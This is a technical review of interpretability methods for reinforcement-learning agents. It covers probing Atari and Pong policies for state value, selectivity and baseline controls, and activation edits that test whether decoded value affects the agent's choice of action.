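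*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses random labels for the same purpose. Its probes predict whether copying in a hidden state from a language model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Success is more common for states early in the chain, so one control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, leaving only position to help predict the label. The score was AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by averages of 0.284 and 0.263 for the two models. For a value probe, a researcher could shuffle the returns among frames with the same distance to the goal and the same step number.

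### How the agent's behaviour narrows the data

An agent's choices determine which states appear in the probe's data. If the corridor agent always starts at distance 2 and walks straight to the goal, the data contain only two cells, and a straight line fits any two values perfectly. Narrow data can also lower a score. A very good agent might earn nearly the same return every time, leaving so little variation to explain that even small errors produce a low R-squared.

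*When Does Reward Teach State?* measured this effect by testing probes that predicted the hidden machine's state on both the agent's own play and random play. For a machine that tracks the remainder after division by five, the score fell from 0.48 on the agent's play to 0.26 on random play. Both scores are accuracies rescaled so that always guessing the most common state doesn't score well, but the rescaling didn't prevent the agent's behaviour from inflating the score.

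Of 153 machines, ten scored at least 0.5 on the agent's own play but below 0.5 on random play. The agents had visited at least 93 per cent of states on average, so the main problem was how often they visited each state rather than which states they missed.

Adding random actions makes the data more varied. When Anand and colleagues collected frames from a PPO agent, they replaced its action with a random one 20 per cent of the time. This is a problem for value probes because the observed returns then reflect the random actions as well as the agent's policy. One way to avoid this is to start each episode with random actions and record only after the agent takes over.

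### Random labels and selectivity

A flexible probe may learn to work out the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this, called selectivity. They probed ELMo, a language model, for the part of speech of each word, using 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Since the language model couldn't have learned these tags, a probe could predict them only by memorising which tag went with which word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

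| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but it was far better at memorising random tags, so its small advantage may come from the probe rather than from ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

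In the corridor, the equivalent control gives each cell a random value. If the layer has one unit per cell, a linear probe fits both the real and the random values perfectly. Selectivity is then zero, correctly indicating that the probe could have fitted any values. If the layer has a single unit that encodes the value, the probe's R-squared on random values averages 0.25, so selectivity is 0.75. But a single unit that encodes distance would have almost the same selectivity, so random labels can reveal memorisation but can't distinguish value from something closely correlated with it.

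The control task also depends on inputs that recur. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe can only guess the random tag of a word it never saw in training. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply control tasks beyond properties of single words. Game frames rarely repeat exactly, so a researcher probing an agent could attach the random labels to cells or rooms that appear in both the training and test sets. If the test set contained only new rooms, every probe would fail the control task, and selectivity would look high even for a probe that can memorize labels.

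Other researchers have questioned what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real ones, because the best model for a control task simply memorises each word's tag. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it always has the same tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe reached 74.48 per cent on random tags, so it looked like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Random tags are easier to learn from a representation that clearly identifies each word, so a high control score isn't due to the probe alone.

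*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring a probe by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, rather than by accuracy. This number is low only if the probe is both accurate and easy to specify or learn, so a probe that succeeds by memorising gets a worse score.

### What a gap between linear and nonlinear probes means

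Suppose the goal can be at either end of the corridor, and a layer has two units. One holds g, which is −1 if the goal is past the left end and +1 if it is past the right. The other holds x, the agent's position, from −2 on the left to 2 on the right. The distance to the goal is

distance = 3 − g·x

If all combinations are equally common, a linear probe for value has an R-squared of 0, because neither unit predicts value on its own. A nonlinear probe can learn the multiplication and reach an R-squared of 1. It scores higher because it computes distance and value itself from the two units, which the network had not combined.

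The same gap could appear if the network had computed value but stored it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover, though the network's nonlinear later layers could still use it. Hewitt and Liang found signs of both possibilities. When they probed for the grammatical links between words, nonlinear probes did better even with every probe tuned for selectivity, and they concluded that some of ELMo's information about syntax was not available to their simpler probe. But on parts of speech, the nonlinear probe often mistook names ending in "s", such as "Systems", for plurals. They suspect that the probe was combining two separate features, one for names and one for plural endings.

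A gap between the linear and nonlinear probes therefore shows that a weighted sum of the activations doesn't fully recover value, but it doesn't show whether the network or the nonlinear probe computed the value. The lack of a gap is also ambiguous. In the layer with one unit per cell, both probes recover value perfectly, even though the network has represented only position.

### Comparing the score with pixels and untrained networks

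A probe trained on the raw pixels shows how much of the score can be achieved without the network. If the agent has memory, its activations may depend on earlier frames, so a fair comparison should give the pixel probe those frames as well as the current one.

An untrained network of the same shape is often a tougher baseline. Anand and colleagues fitted linear probes to recover facts such as object positions and scores in 22 Atari games. Always guessing the most common value gave an average F1 of 0.14, while probes on an untrained network reached 0.44. The best method that learned without labels reached 0.68, and a network trained directly on the labels reached 0.82, which roughly indicates the best achievable score. The untrained network's score varied widely between games. It was 0.17 in Pong and 0.75 in the adventure game HERO, so a probe score of 0.75 would be impressive in Pong but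 would only match random weights in HERO.

A probe can score about as well on an untrained network as on a trained one even if training taught the network something. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe tagged parts of speech with 96.6 per cent accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 per cent on an untrained version. But its selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on tags assigned to words at random, was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. Individual words were easier to identify from the untrained network's output, so the probe could rely more on memorising their tags.

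A higher probe score on the trained network than on an untrained one doesn't prove that the trained network computes value either, since training might only have made objects and positions easier to read. Belinkov describes a control for this in language models, in which researchers train a network on data where the property of interest never varies, so the network has no reason to learn it. Probes sometimes recovered the property anyway. For an agent, one could train a network with the same architecture in the same game but with a different reward, then probe it for value under the original reward. If that probe scored as well as the original, the score would reflect features that are useful for playing the game in general, not an estimate of the return that the original agent learned to pursue.

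## What have probes recovered from Atari agents and a Pong agent?

Researchers have probed networks that take in Atari screens for game variables such as the position of a ball, for the reward in the current frame, and for state value. Most of these studies probed an encoder, a network that turns a screen into a list of features, trained on recorded frames before any policy existed. Probing an encoder shows what information a policy could get from its input, but a trained policy may keep different information. Of the value and reward probes described below, only those in the Pong project examined a trained actor. The main evidence about game variables in trained agents is a short appendix from 2019.

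### Game variables from the console's memory

The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of memory, where each game stores variables such as the positions of its objects, the clock and the current room. Anand and colleagues used annotated copies of the games' code to work out which byte holds which variable in 22 games. Their benchmark, AtariARI, can therefore label every frame automatically. It covers about 300 variables in total, from five in Pitfall to 41 in Asteroids. Pong's six variables are the heights of the two paddles, the two coordinates of the ball, and the two scores.

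A byte can take 256 values, so each probe is a linear classifier with 256 classes. The researchers fitted each probe to 35,000 frames and tested it on 10,000, leaving out variables that hardly changed. All wrong predictions count equally, so if the ball's position is 97, predicting 98 is scored the same as predicting 200.

Anand and colleagues built the benchmark mainly to compare encoders trained without labels, including their own, called ST-DIM. It learns to match each frame with the frame that really followed it, among others taken from different moments. Training maximises

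Σ log [ exp f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(xᵢ, yⱼ) ], where f(x, y) = φ(x)ᵀ W φ(y)

Here xᵢ is a frame, yᵢ is the frame after it, the yⱼ are all the candidates, φ(x) is the encoder's list of features, and W is a table of learned weights. ST-DIM applies this to small patches of the screen as well as to the whole frame. Because f compares features using only W, training favours features that are linearly predictable from one another, and these may also suit a linear probe.

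The patches help ST-DIM represent small objects. On frames from random play, probes on its features located balls and missiles with an F1 of 0.51, compared to 0.19 for an untrained network. An encoder trained to reproduce the whole screen scored 0.18, probably because getting a few pixels wrong adds little to its training loss. Small objects matter for value because in Pong, for example, the position of the ball largely determines who wins the next point.

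### What the trained PPO agents retained

In their appendix, Anand and colleagues also probed PPO agents trained for 50 million frames. Each agent had the same kind of encoder followed by two linear layers, one for the policy and one for value. The probes used frames from the agents' own play. The table gives the F1 scores for five of the games and the average for all 22.

| Game | Agent's average game score | Always guessing the most common value | Untrained network | PPO agent |
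|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Boxing | 93.3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Breakout | 580.4 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Average of 22 games | | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The trained agents did worse than an untrained network in 20 of the 22 games, tied with it in Asteroids, and did better only in Tennis. The Tennis result is odd because even a network trained directly on the labels reached only 0.61 on that agent's frames.

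Five of the agents, including those for Montezuma's Revenge and Tennis, had barely learned to play, with average game scores of zero or less. Across the other 17 games, the probes still average lower on the PPO agents (0.26) than on the untrained network (0.35). The Pong agent won every point, but its features did no better than those of a network with random weights.

A winning Pong agent must respond to the ball, but it may need only the ball's height relative to its paddle, which could explain why the ball's position is so hard to read. A feature that held this difference would be enough for the actor to choose whether to move up or down. But a probe couldn't recover either byte from it, because a difference of 5 is possible with the ball at height 60 or at height 160. Nothing has optimised an untrained network to favour one detail over another, and many details survive its random mixing.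 This explanation fits Garcin and colleagues' finding that actors discard information they don't need, but the appendix includes no test of it.

We can also infer very little about value from the low scores. The policy and value heads share the encoder, so the critic's estimate is linearly decodable from the encoder's features by construction, even when object positions are not.

Anand and colleagues call this a first attempt and say the preliminary results need thorough investigation with other policies and models. They also mention earlier arguments that agents which learn without a model of their environment have trouble encoding high-level facts about it. The appendix supports that view for one algorithm and one architecture, using a strict test of exact values. This early result is not a sound basis for conclusions about current agents.

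### Later probes of Atari networks

Later researchers improved the labels and applied similar probes to other kinds of network. *OCAtari* (2023) points out that an object's position in memory may not match its position on the screen, because a game can shift the object when drawing it. For some games, AtariARI's labels are therefore incomplete or don't contain enough information to play the game. OCAtari calculates the visible positions and checks whether an object has been destroyed.

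*Unsupervised Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games* (2023) followed Anand and colleagues' probing procedure in 20 games with part of the screen hidden. It too studied encoders, using frames from random play.

More recently, Xinyu Zhang's *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* probed two world models (networks that learn to simulate a game) trained on Breakout and Pong. Linear probes recovered the objects' positions and the game scores, and nonlinear probes did only marginally better. Shifting the hidden activations along the probes' directions produced correlated changes in the models' predictions. These results don't contradict the poor probe results for the PPO agents, because a world model must track the ball to predict the next screen, whereas a policy can discard anything that doesn't affect its action.

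*When Does Reward Teach State?* probes trained policies and compares them with better baselines than the 2019 appendix had. But its agents steer small hidden machines, so its results don't show whether a modern Atari policy would do better than the ones from 2019.

### Reward and expert action from frozen encoders

Labels from a console's memory exist only for games that someone has reverse-engineered. Zhang and colleagues wanted a test that would work more widely, so they used two labels that many gameplay recordings include: whether a reward arrives in the current frame, and which action an expert takes in that frame.

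They first pretrained encoders on 1.5 million frames recorded while another agent was still learning. Each encoder learned to predict its own features a few steps ahead, and most also learned to identify the action that led from one frame to the next. Pretraining did not use the game's rewards. They then froze each encoder and used 100,000 other frames for linear probes, fitting the probes on four fifths and evaluating them on the rest. They also trained a new agent on top of each frozen encoder for 100,000 steps, or about two hours of human play, to test whether the probe scores predicted its performance.

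*On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used the same two probes and extended the comparison from nine games to 26. It proposed an encoder that also learns to make its features independent of one another. This prevents collapse, in which the features shrink to a few dimensions and many different screens look alike. The table summarises both studies, with a later game score of 0 matching random play and 1 matching a human.

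| | Zhang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 9 | 26 |
| Pretrained encoders compared | 9 | 11 |
| F1 for reward | 0.53 to 0.70 | 0.53 to 0.71 |
| F1 for expert action | 0.23 to 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.27 |
| Later game score | 0.24 to 0.96 | 0.22 to 0.50 |
| Rank correlation of reward F1 with later score | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Rank correlation of action F1 with later score | 0.53 | 0.89 |

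The rank correlations follow from the scores listed in each paper. To calculate one, rank the n encoders by probe score and again by later game score, and let d be the difference between an encoder's two ranks. Then

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1))

For reward in the first study, the squared rank differences sum to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/720, or 0.93. Encoders whose features made reward easier to predict nearly always led to better agents. Zhang and colleagues themselves report a lower correlation for action, 0.39, apparently from seven of the nine encoders.

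The result for reward is strongest when the games are averaged together. Zhang and colleagues found a statistically significant correlation at the 1 per cent level in only three of the nine individual games. They also tried the AtariARI probes on the four games that both benchmarks cover. In those games, reward correlated more strongly with later scores (0.78) than the memory variables did (0.53), although four games is a small sample.

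The encoder's general quality could raise both the probe's score and the agent's, so these results don't show that the agents did well because they used the reward information. If an encoder gives similar features to many different screens, those features are of little use to either a probe or an agent. One encoder trained with a single objective partly collapsed in this way, and its F1 fell to 0.26 for reward and 0.06 for action.

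A linear probe could detect reward with an F1 of about 0.68 even from an encoder trained without rewards. The encoder can't have learned which events earn points in Seaquest or Boxing. It learned to represent the screen, and the probe learned from its labels which parts of that representation go with points. So if a probe detects reward equally well from a policy's layers, that is no evidence that training on reward put the information there.

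### Why reward now is a weak stand-in for value

Zhang and colleagues justify the reward probe by noting that reward is related to value with a very small discount factor. They suggest treating how well the features predict reward as a lower bound on how well they can encode value. Lee and colleagues similarly use the two probe scores as a proxy for whether an agent could learn the expert's policy and value function.

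With realistic discount factors, the current reward is only loosely related to the value. The agents that Zhang and colleagues trained used a γ of 0.99. If the same reward arrived at every step, the current one would contribute 1 − γ, or 1 per cent, of the value, and rewards at least ten steps away would contribute 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. In the actual games, most frames bring no reward. In early play, only 1.5 per cent of frames in Seaquest and 13.2 per cent in Krull brought one.

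Zhang and colleagues also applied reward probes to the features that their prediction network predicted for several steps ahead. For one of the better encoders, the F1 was 0.675 for the current frame, 0.395 for the fifth prediction and 0.302 for the tenth. Some of this drop comes from errors in the prediction network, so it doesn't measure only what the encoder's features contain. Even so, a good score for the current frame doesn't guarantee a good one for rewards further ahead.

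The "lower bound" is also not strict. If a game shows a bright flash whenever the agent scores, a feature that detects the flash would get a perfect score on the reward test but could be useless for predicting the next point. Conversely, a single unit that held the exact value could fail the test, because a frame can have a value of 1 whether a reward arrives now or a larger one arrives later. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if rewarded frames look very different from the rest, even an untrained network may separate them, and the test can no longer rank encoders.

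### The Pong project

Dumas and colleagues looked for state value in a trained actor. They trained PPO agents on a two-player version of Pong, first against themselves and then against a mix of their current and earlier versions. In some agents the actor and critic shared a trunk, and in others they were separate networks. They mostly studied the most capable agent with separate networks, so any value information they found in its actor would not be the result of training a value head on the same layers.

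Supervised probes learned to reproduce the critic's output from the activations at each layer. Unsupervised probes had no value labels and relied on Pong being a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

Hänni, one of the project's members, had set out the general idea in an earlier theoretical piece. A researcher writes down relations that a concept must satisfy and searches the network for a feature that satisfies them, without labelling examples of the concept. In a language model, for example, a feature that represents truth should take opposite values for a statement and its negation. A researcher who doesn't know what a network values could still look for a feature that behaves like value.

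In Pong, every moment of a game provides a pair of inputs, s and s′, which are the same situation from the point of view of each player. If the probe's readout f is value, then f(s) should equal −f(s′). The first part of the loss therefore penalises any departure from this:

L_consistency = (f(s) + f(s′))²

A probe that always outputs zero would satisfy this perfectly, so the second part rewards outputs close to 1 or −1:

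L_informative = (1 − |f(s)|)² + (1 − |f(s′)|)²

The probe minimises L_consistency + α·L_informative, where α sets the weight of the second part.

In the critic's late layers, the unsupervised probe found directions that resembled value, but only with some versions of the informative term. In the actor, it instead found which side of the court the ball was on and which side it was approaching. These two features also dominated the earlier layers, and changing α didn't help much.

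### Why the unsupervised probe found the ball

The loss largely explains this failure. The table shows the loss for several possible readouts, using invented numbers for the value.

| What the probe reads out | f(s) | f(s′) | L_consistency | L_informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Always one | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Value during an even rally | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 1.62 |
| Value just after the other player misses | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0 | 0.005 |
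| Whether the ball is on the player's own side | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The ball is on only one player's side at a time, so the ball's side has the same symmetry as value. It is also always fully informative, whereas value stays near zero for most of an even rally. The ball's side therefore gets a perfect loss for every α and beats value on the measure meant to find it. The ball's direction does equally well. If these features are easy to read from a layer, the probe will naturally find them.

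Hänni had anticipated that unintended features might also satisfy the chosen relations. The expected value of any random quantity would satisfy even a much longer list of relations for utility. Restricting the search to features that are useful to the network is supposed to help, but the ball's position is useful for playing Pong, so this restriction probably wouldn't exclude it.

One remedy is to remove the obvious features first. A researcher could group the frames by which side the ball is on and subtract each group's average activations, so that the groups no longer differ on average. Dumas and colleagues tried a normalisation like this but never tested it thoroughly. They think it might be feasible in Pong, where the distracting features are few and known. In a more complex game, a researcher would have to identify them all, which may be hard without some supervision.

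Another remedy is to add a constraint that value satisfies but the ball's position violates. By the Bellman equation, value shouldn't jump when something entirely predictable happens and no reward arrives. A readout of the ball's side flips between 1 and −1 each time the ball crosses the middle, so it would incur a penalty for predictable jumps. The Pong project didn't use this penalty or a related constraint that Hänni suggests for locating search, in which the value of a situation must equal the highest value among the options considered.

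### What the supervised probe recovered from the actor

Dumas and colleagues report that the supervised probes did recover value from the actor. This is the most direct evidence from an Atari game that an actor with its own layers contains decodable value. But the evidence is very weak, because they calculated no score such as R-squared and instead judged the probes from videos of play with the probes' outputs. They note that they did not compare the outputs quantitatively with the actual discounted rewards or the critic's estimates. They also made no comparison with the raw screen or an untrained network.

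The labels were also poor. The critic's prediction stayed close to even until the ball had passed one of the players, and only then moved clearly towards a win or a loss. A probe could reproduce these labels from little more than whether the ball is behind a paddle, and whose paddle it is. This is visible on the screen, so matching the labels requires no forecast of who will win the point.

Dumas and colleagues interpret this as the critic having difficulty estimating value, but Pong itself may be part of the reason. When two evenly matched players rarely miss, the true expected return is close to zero for most of a rally. An accurate critic's estimates would differ from theirs mainly just before a miss, when the ball is approaching and the paddle is too far away to reach it. Probing those moments would show whether the actor predicts losing the point, but the labels were least informative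 there.

Pong can also be played with a very simple policy. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) converted trained recurrent Atari policies into finite state machines. In the Pong machine, each observation determined the next state, and therefore the action, regardless of the previous state, so the policy reacted only to the current screen. It could still have computed a value from that screen, but its behaviour didn't require one.

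The choice of layer also matters. One reader of the Pong write-up asked whether an actor would be more likely to represent value in its middle layers than at the end, where the action is nearly determined. The researchers replied that they had probed the middle layers, but that features for the ball's side and direction were very prominent there. They had also trained agents whose actor and critic shared a trunk, but never examined them, so they have no comparison showing how much the critic's training adds to the layers the actor uses.

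The same reader suggested a better test, which the researchers agreed would be a good addition. It would use artificial frames in which the paddle misses the ball by an increasing distance. The ball would stay in the same place while the player's prospects worsened, so a readout of value should fall while a readout of the ball's side should not change. Tools for making such frames now exist. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) edits the console's memory to alter parts of a game, with more than 224 variations across over 33 games, to check whether agents rely on shortcuts. The same technique could place the paddle wherever the test requires. The value probe would still have to outperform a probe given only the distance between the ball and the paddle, since that distance alone may be enough to predict a miss.

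## How can one test whether decoded value affects the choice of action?

To test whether an agent acts on decoded value, a researcher runs the network on an observation, edits the activations at one layer, runs the remaining layers, and compares the action probabilities with those from an unedited run.

### Four kinds of edit

Let h be the activations at a layer, w the weights of a linear value probe, b its constant, and ‖w‖ the length of w. The simplest edit adds the probe's direction to the activations:

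h′ = h + α·w/‖w‖

Here α is the length of the edit, and the probe's output rises by α·‖w‖. If α is fixed, the added term is a steering vector that raises the decoded value by the same amount in every state.

A researcher may instead want to set the decoded value to a target t. The smallest edit that does this is

h′ = h + ((t − w·h − b)/‖w‖²)·w

The edit points along w because movement at right angles to w would make the edit longer without changing the probe's output. If a layer has two units and w = (3, 4), raising the output by 0.171 means adding about 0.021 to the first unit and 0.027 to the second. *DIAL* (2026) and *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) use versions of this edit to steer language and vision-language models, and make no change when the score has already reached the target.

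Another option is to remove the direction by projection. If m is the average of h over many states, then

h′ = h − (w·(h − m)/‖w‖²)·w

gives the probe the same output in every state. A new probe may still find value along other directions, so a method called iterative nullspace projection keeps training new probes and removing their directions until none succeeds.

The last kind of edit swaps in activations from another episode. To transfer only what lies along w, the researcher computes

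h′ = h_target + (w·(h_source − h_target)/‖w‖²)·w

where h_target comes from the episode under test and h_source from the other one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the general form:

h′ = A⁻¹((I − D)·A·h_target + D·A·h_source)

The matrix A re-expresses the activations in new coordinates, D selects which coordinates to swap, and A⁻¹ converts the result back. Swapping a whole layer is simpler but transfers everything the layer contains, so researchers have also swapped small parts of a layer, for example in maze-solving agents.

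*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) shows how to check which part of a swapped-in hidden state matters. Its agents have memory and usually took about 250 steps to converge in a new episode, but only about 50 when they started with a hidden state saved after convergence. They still took about 50 when the researchers kept only the dimensions picked out by a correlation analysis and randomised the rest. They took about 250 again when the researchers randomised the picked dimensions and kept the others.

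| Edit | What a predicted change in action shows | What a null result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Add the probe direction | Later layers respond to something along w | They may respond to value along another direction, or need a larger edit |
| Set the output to a target | They respond to the decoded quantity by roughly the right amount | They may respond to value along another direction |
| Remove the direction | The agent's usual choice depends on something along w | A copy of the information may survive |
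| Swap in another episode's activations | The swapped part carries something that makes the agent act differently in the two episodes | The difference may lie in the unswapped part, or both episodes may call for the same action |

Even a positive result doesn't show whether the network responds to value or to a correlate such as position. The methods can also give conflicting results. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), erasing a decoded direction lowered a language model's performance by 3.6 percentage points, but steering along a fixed direction didn't correct its errors.

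### Comparing with random edits of the same size

Almost any large enough edit to a network's activations will change its output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, compared edits of equal length in four language models. The outputs were only 37.6 per cent more sensitive to edits along linear-probe directions than to random ones. Researchers should therefore compare an edit to decoded value with many random edits of the same length, and count how often each kind produces the predicted action rather than any change at all.

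Comparing an edit with a random one can show that an apparent success did not depend on the chosen direction. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways to choose a direction that would make a model answer correctly, and none helped consistently. One raised the reward during training, but on 12 new tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same size. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) also recommends comparing with an edit towards the wrong target, which should produce a different but equally predictable result.

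Two edits of the same length can disturb a network by different amounts. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore compare directions at equal levels of side effect. They measure the side effect as the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between a model's predictions on unrelated text with and without the edit. For an agent, the unrelated inputs could be states where the edited quantity shouldn't affect the choice of action.

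A null result can also come from a poor choice of test cases. If an action has a probability of 0.5, an edit that raises its score before the softmax by 1 raises its probability to 0.73. If the action starts at 0.001, the same edit raises it only to 0.0027. In practice, Shafran and Geva found that as long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5 per cent of the probability their edits added went to the 2.5 per cent of tokens that were already most likely. An effect is therefore easier to detect in states where the agent is undecided.

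*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) illustrates two other problems. The model never answered truthfully even before it was steered, so the experiment couldn't have detected an edit that made it less truthful. Steering in the same direction on every trial can also help on some trials and hurt on others, leaving the average unchanged. For example, if the goal is equally often at either end of a corridor, steering the agent left would help in half the episodes and hurt in the rest.

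### Why a good readout can be a poor steering direction

Suppose one unit in a layer holds the value plus some noise, v + n, and another holds the same noise, n. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so w = (1, −1), and its output is exactly v. If the next layer adds the two units together, it responds to value, because a higher v raises the sum. But an edit along w raises one unit and lowers the other by the same amount, so the sum stays the same. The edit therefore has no effect, even though the probe is perfect and the network uses value. Raising only the first unit, as a real increase in value would, does change the sum.

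Sadeghi and Becker tested how often the two directions differ. They built a range of directions for telling two classes of text apart:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations for the two classes, and Σ describes how activations vary within a class. When λ is small, the direction corrects for shared noise, as (1, −1) does above. When λ is large, it approaches the difference between the averages, (1, 0) in the example. In a comparison of probing and steering for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference between the averages than the best direction for probing in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. *Represented but Not Used* found a similar gap when steering language-model agents by action value.

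An edit can also fail because the information survives elsewhere. If later layers average two copies of the value, editing one has half the expected effect. If later layers can recompute the value from the agent's position, removing it from one layer may have no effect. The agent also receives a new observation after every step and can recompute the original value from it.

Large edits can cause false positives. In the corridor, value never exceeds 1, so a unit that switches on only when value is above 2 would never affect the agent's normal play. Setting the value to 5 might switch that unit on and make the agent turn round, which would look like evidence that the agent acts on value. Grant and colleagues call such cases pernicious. They call unnatural activations harmless if the unnatural part doesn't affect the later layers, though this depends on what the researcher is claiming.

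Swapping activations between real episodes can still produce unnatural ones. Grant and colleagues consider natural activations that fill a disc of radius r around a centre. If two of them lie at (r, 0) and (0, r) relative to the centre, taking the first coordinate from the first point and the second coordinate from the second point gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They also found unnatural activations when they tested three widely used methods on real networks. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how often successful swaps work through normally dormant pathways.

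### Why editing state value may change nothing

Even a perfect edit to V(s) may not affect the action. At distance 2 in the corridor, the agent that always walks to the goal has a Q of 0.9 for stepping towards it and 0.729 for stepping away. Suppose a different network calculates these two numbers and chooses with a softmax:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/T)

The sum is over the available actions, and the temperature T controls how random the choice is. The table shows the effect of several edits with T = 0.1.

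| Edit | Q towards the goal | Q away | Probability of stepping towards the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.729 | 85% |
| Raise both by 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.779 | 85% |
| Set both to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Exchange the two | 0.729 | 0.9 | 15% |

Raising both by the same amount multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax by the same factor, which cancels. Shafran and Geva's formula generalises this to any small edit. If z(a) is the score that the network gives action a before the softmax, and Δz(a) is how much the edit changes it, then

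Δπ(a) ≈ π(a)·(Δz(a) − Σ π(a′)·Δz(a′))

An action becomes more probable only if its score rises by more than the average rise across all actions, weighted by their current probabilities. If all the scores rise equally, the probabilities stay the same.

Since Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a), a network could calculate V(s) and the advantages separately, add them together, and pass the results to a softmax. Editing V(s) would then shift every action's score equally and leave the action probabilities unchanged. A null result therefore can't distinguish this network from one that ignores value. If the edit does change the action, it may have accidentally altered the advantages, because the directions that encode value and advantage overlap.

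Training is insensitive to the same thing. An appendix to *When Does Reward Teach State?* proves that the expected learning signal from a single action, in a basic policy-gradient method, is at most

½·(max Q − min Q)·(average length of ∇ log π)

where the maximum and minimum are over the available actions, and ∇ log π is the change in the network's weights that would most increase the log-probability of the chosen action. Adding a constant to every Q leaves the bound unchanged, and if all the actions are equally good, the expected signal is exactly zero.

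### Editing differences between actions

A decisive test has to change which action has the higher decoded value. The researcher could train a probe on the difference D(s) = Q(s, left) − Q(s, right), then use the smallest-edit formula to reverse the sign of the probe's output. Labelling the data takes extra work because a trained agent rarely takes the worse action. The researcher could restart from the same state several times, force each action in turn, let the agent continue as usual, and average the returns for each action.

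If the network compares the values of the neighbouring cells, the researcher can swap those instead. At distance 2 they are 1 and 0.81, so both stay within the network's normal range. Probes for the agent's position and for V(s) should give the same outputs before and after the swap. If they don't, the agent may have turned round because the edit changed the network's representation of the agent's position.

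In some networks, editing V(s) alone could affect the choice of action. An agent might explore more when its prospects are poor, for example by using a temperature of 0.1 when V(s) is high and 0.5 when it is low. Lowering the decoded value at distance 2 would then reduce the probability of stepping towards the goal from 85 to 58 per cent, although that step would remain the more likely choice. An agent might also prefer safer actions when it expects to win.

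V(s) could also matter if the agent compares it to something that the edit doesn't change. For example, an agent that can quit at any time for a guaranteed reward of 0.8 should keep going at distance 2, where V(s) is 0.9. If a researcher sets the decoded value to 0.7, the agent should quit. Likewise, an agent with memory might turn back whenever the value is lower than on the previous step. In all these cases, the researcher should specify the expected change before making the edit, because otherwise almost any change could be interpreted as caution or exploration.

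### Editing what an agent knows about its task

Three experiments from 2026 edited the internals of agents trained to act. None of them decoded or edited value, but they show what can happen when a researcher tries to change an agent's choice this way.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* used a probe to decode a machine's hidden state, then made an edit along the decoded direction. In one task, the agent wins if a sequence contains an even number of 1s. If the agent controls the last symbol, it should choose 1 when the count so far is odd and 0 when it is even. Changing the decoded state from even to odd should therefore change its choice from 0 to 1. In every task, the machine's rules determine which symbol the agent should prefer after the edit.

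Seven of the agents were trained with an extra loss that taught them the state. In these, the state edit produced the predicted symbol in 32 to 68 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 21 per cent for a random edit of the same length. Five others learned from reward alone to make a sequence end in 101. In those, the state edit did so in 4 to 47 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 7 per cent for random edits. Three of the five responded more to the state edit than to a random one.

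These five agents differed only in their random seeds, so whether an agent uses decodable information can depend on chance in training. A result from one trained agent, such as the agent the Pong project mostly studied, may not hold for another.

The test worked because the state determines the action. In the even-number task, an agent that controls the last symbol can always win, so V is 1 whether the count is odd or even. Editing the state should therefore reverse the agent's choice, but it is unclear how editing V would affect it. The same tasks would suit a test of action value, because a solver can calculate the exact Q of every symbol. A researcher could then edit the difference between these values.

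### Editing what an agent knows about its partner

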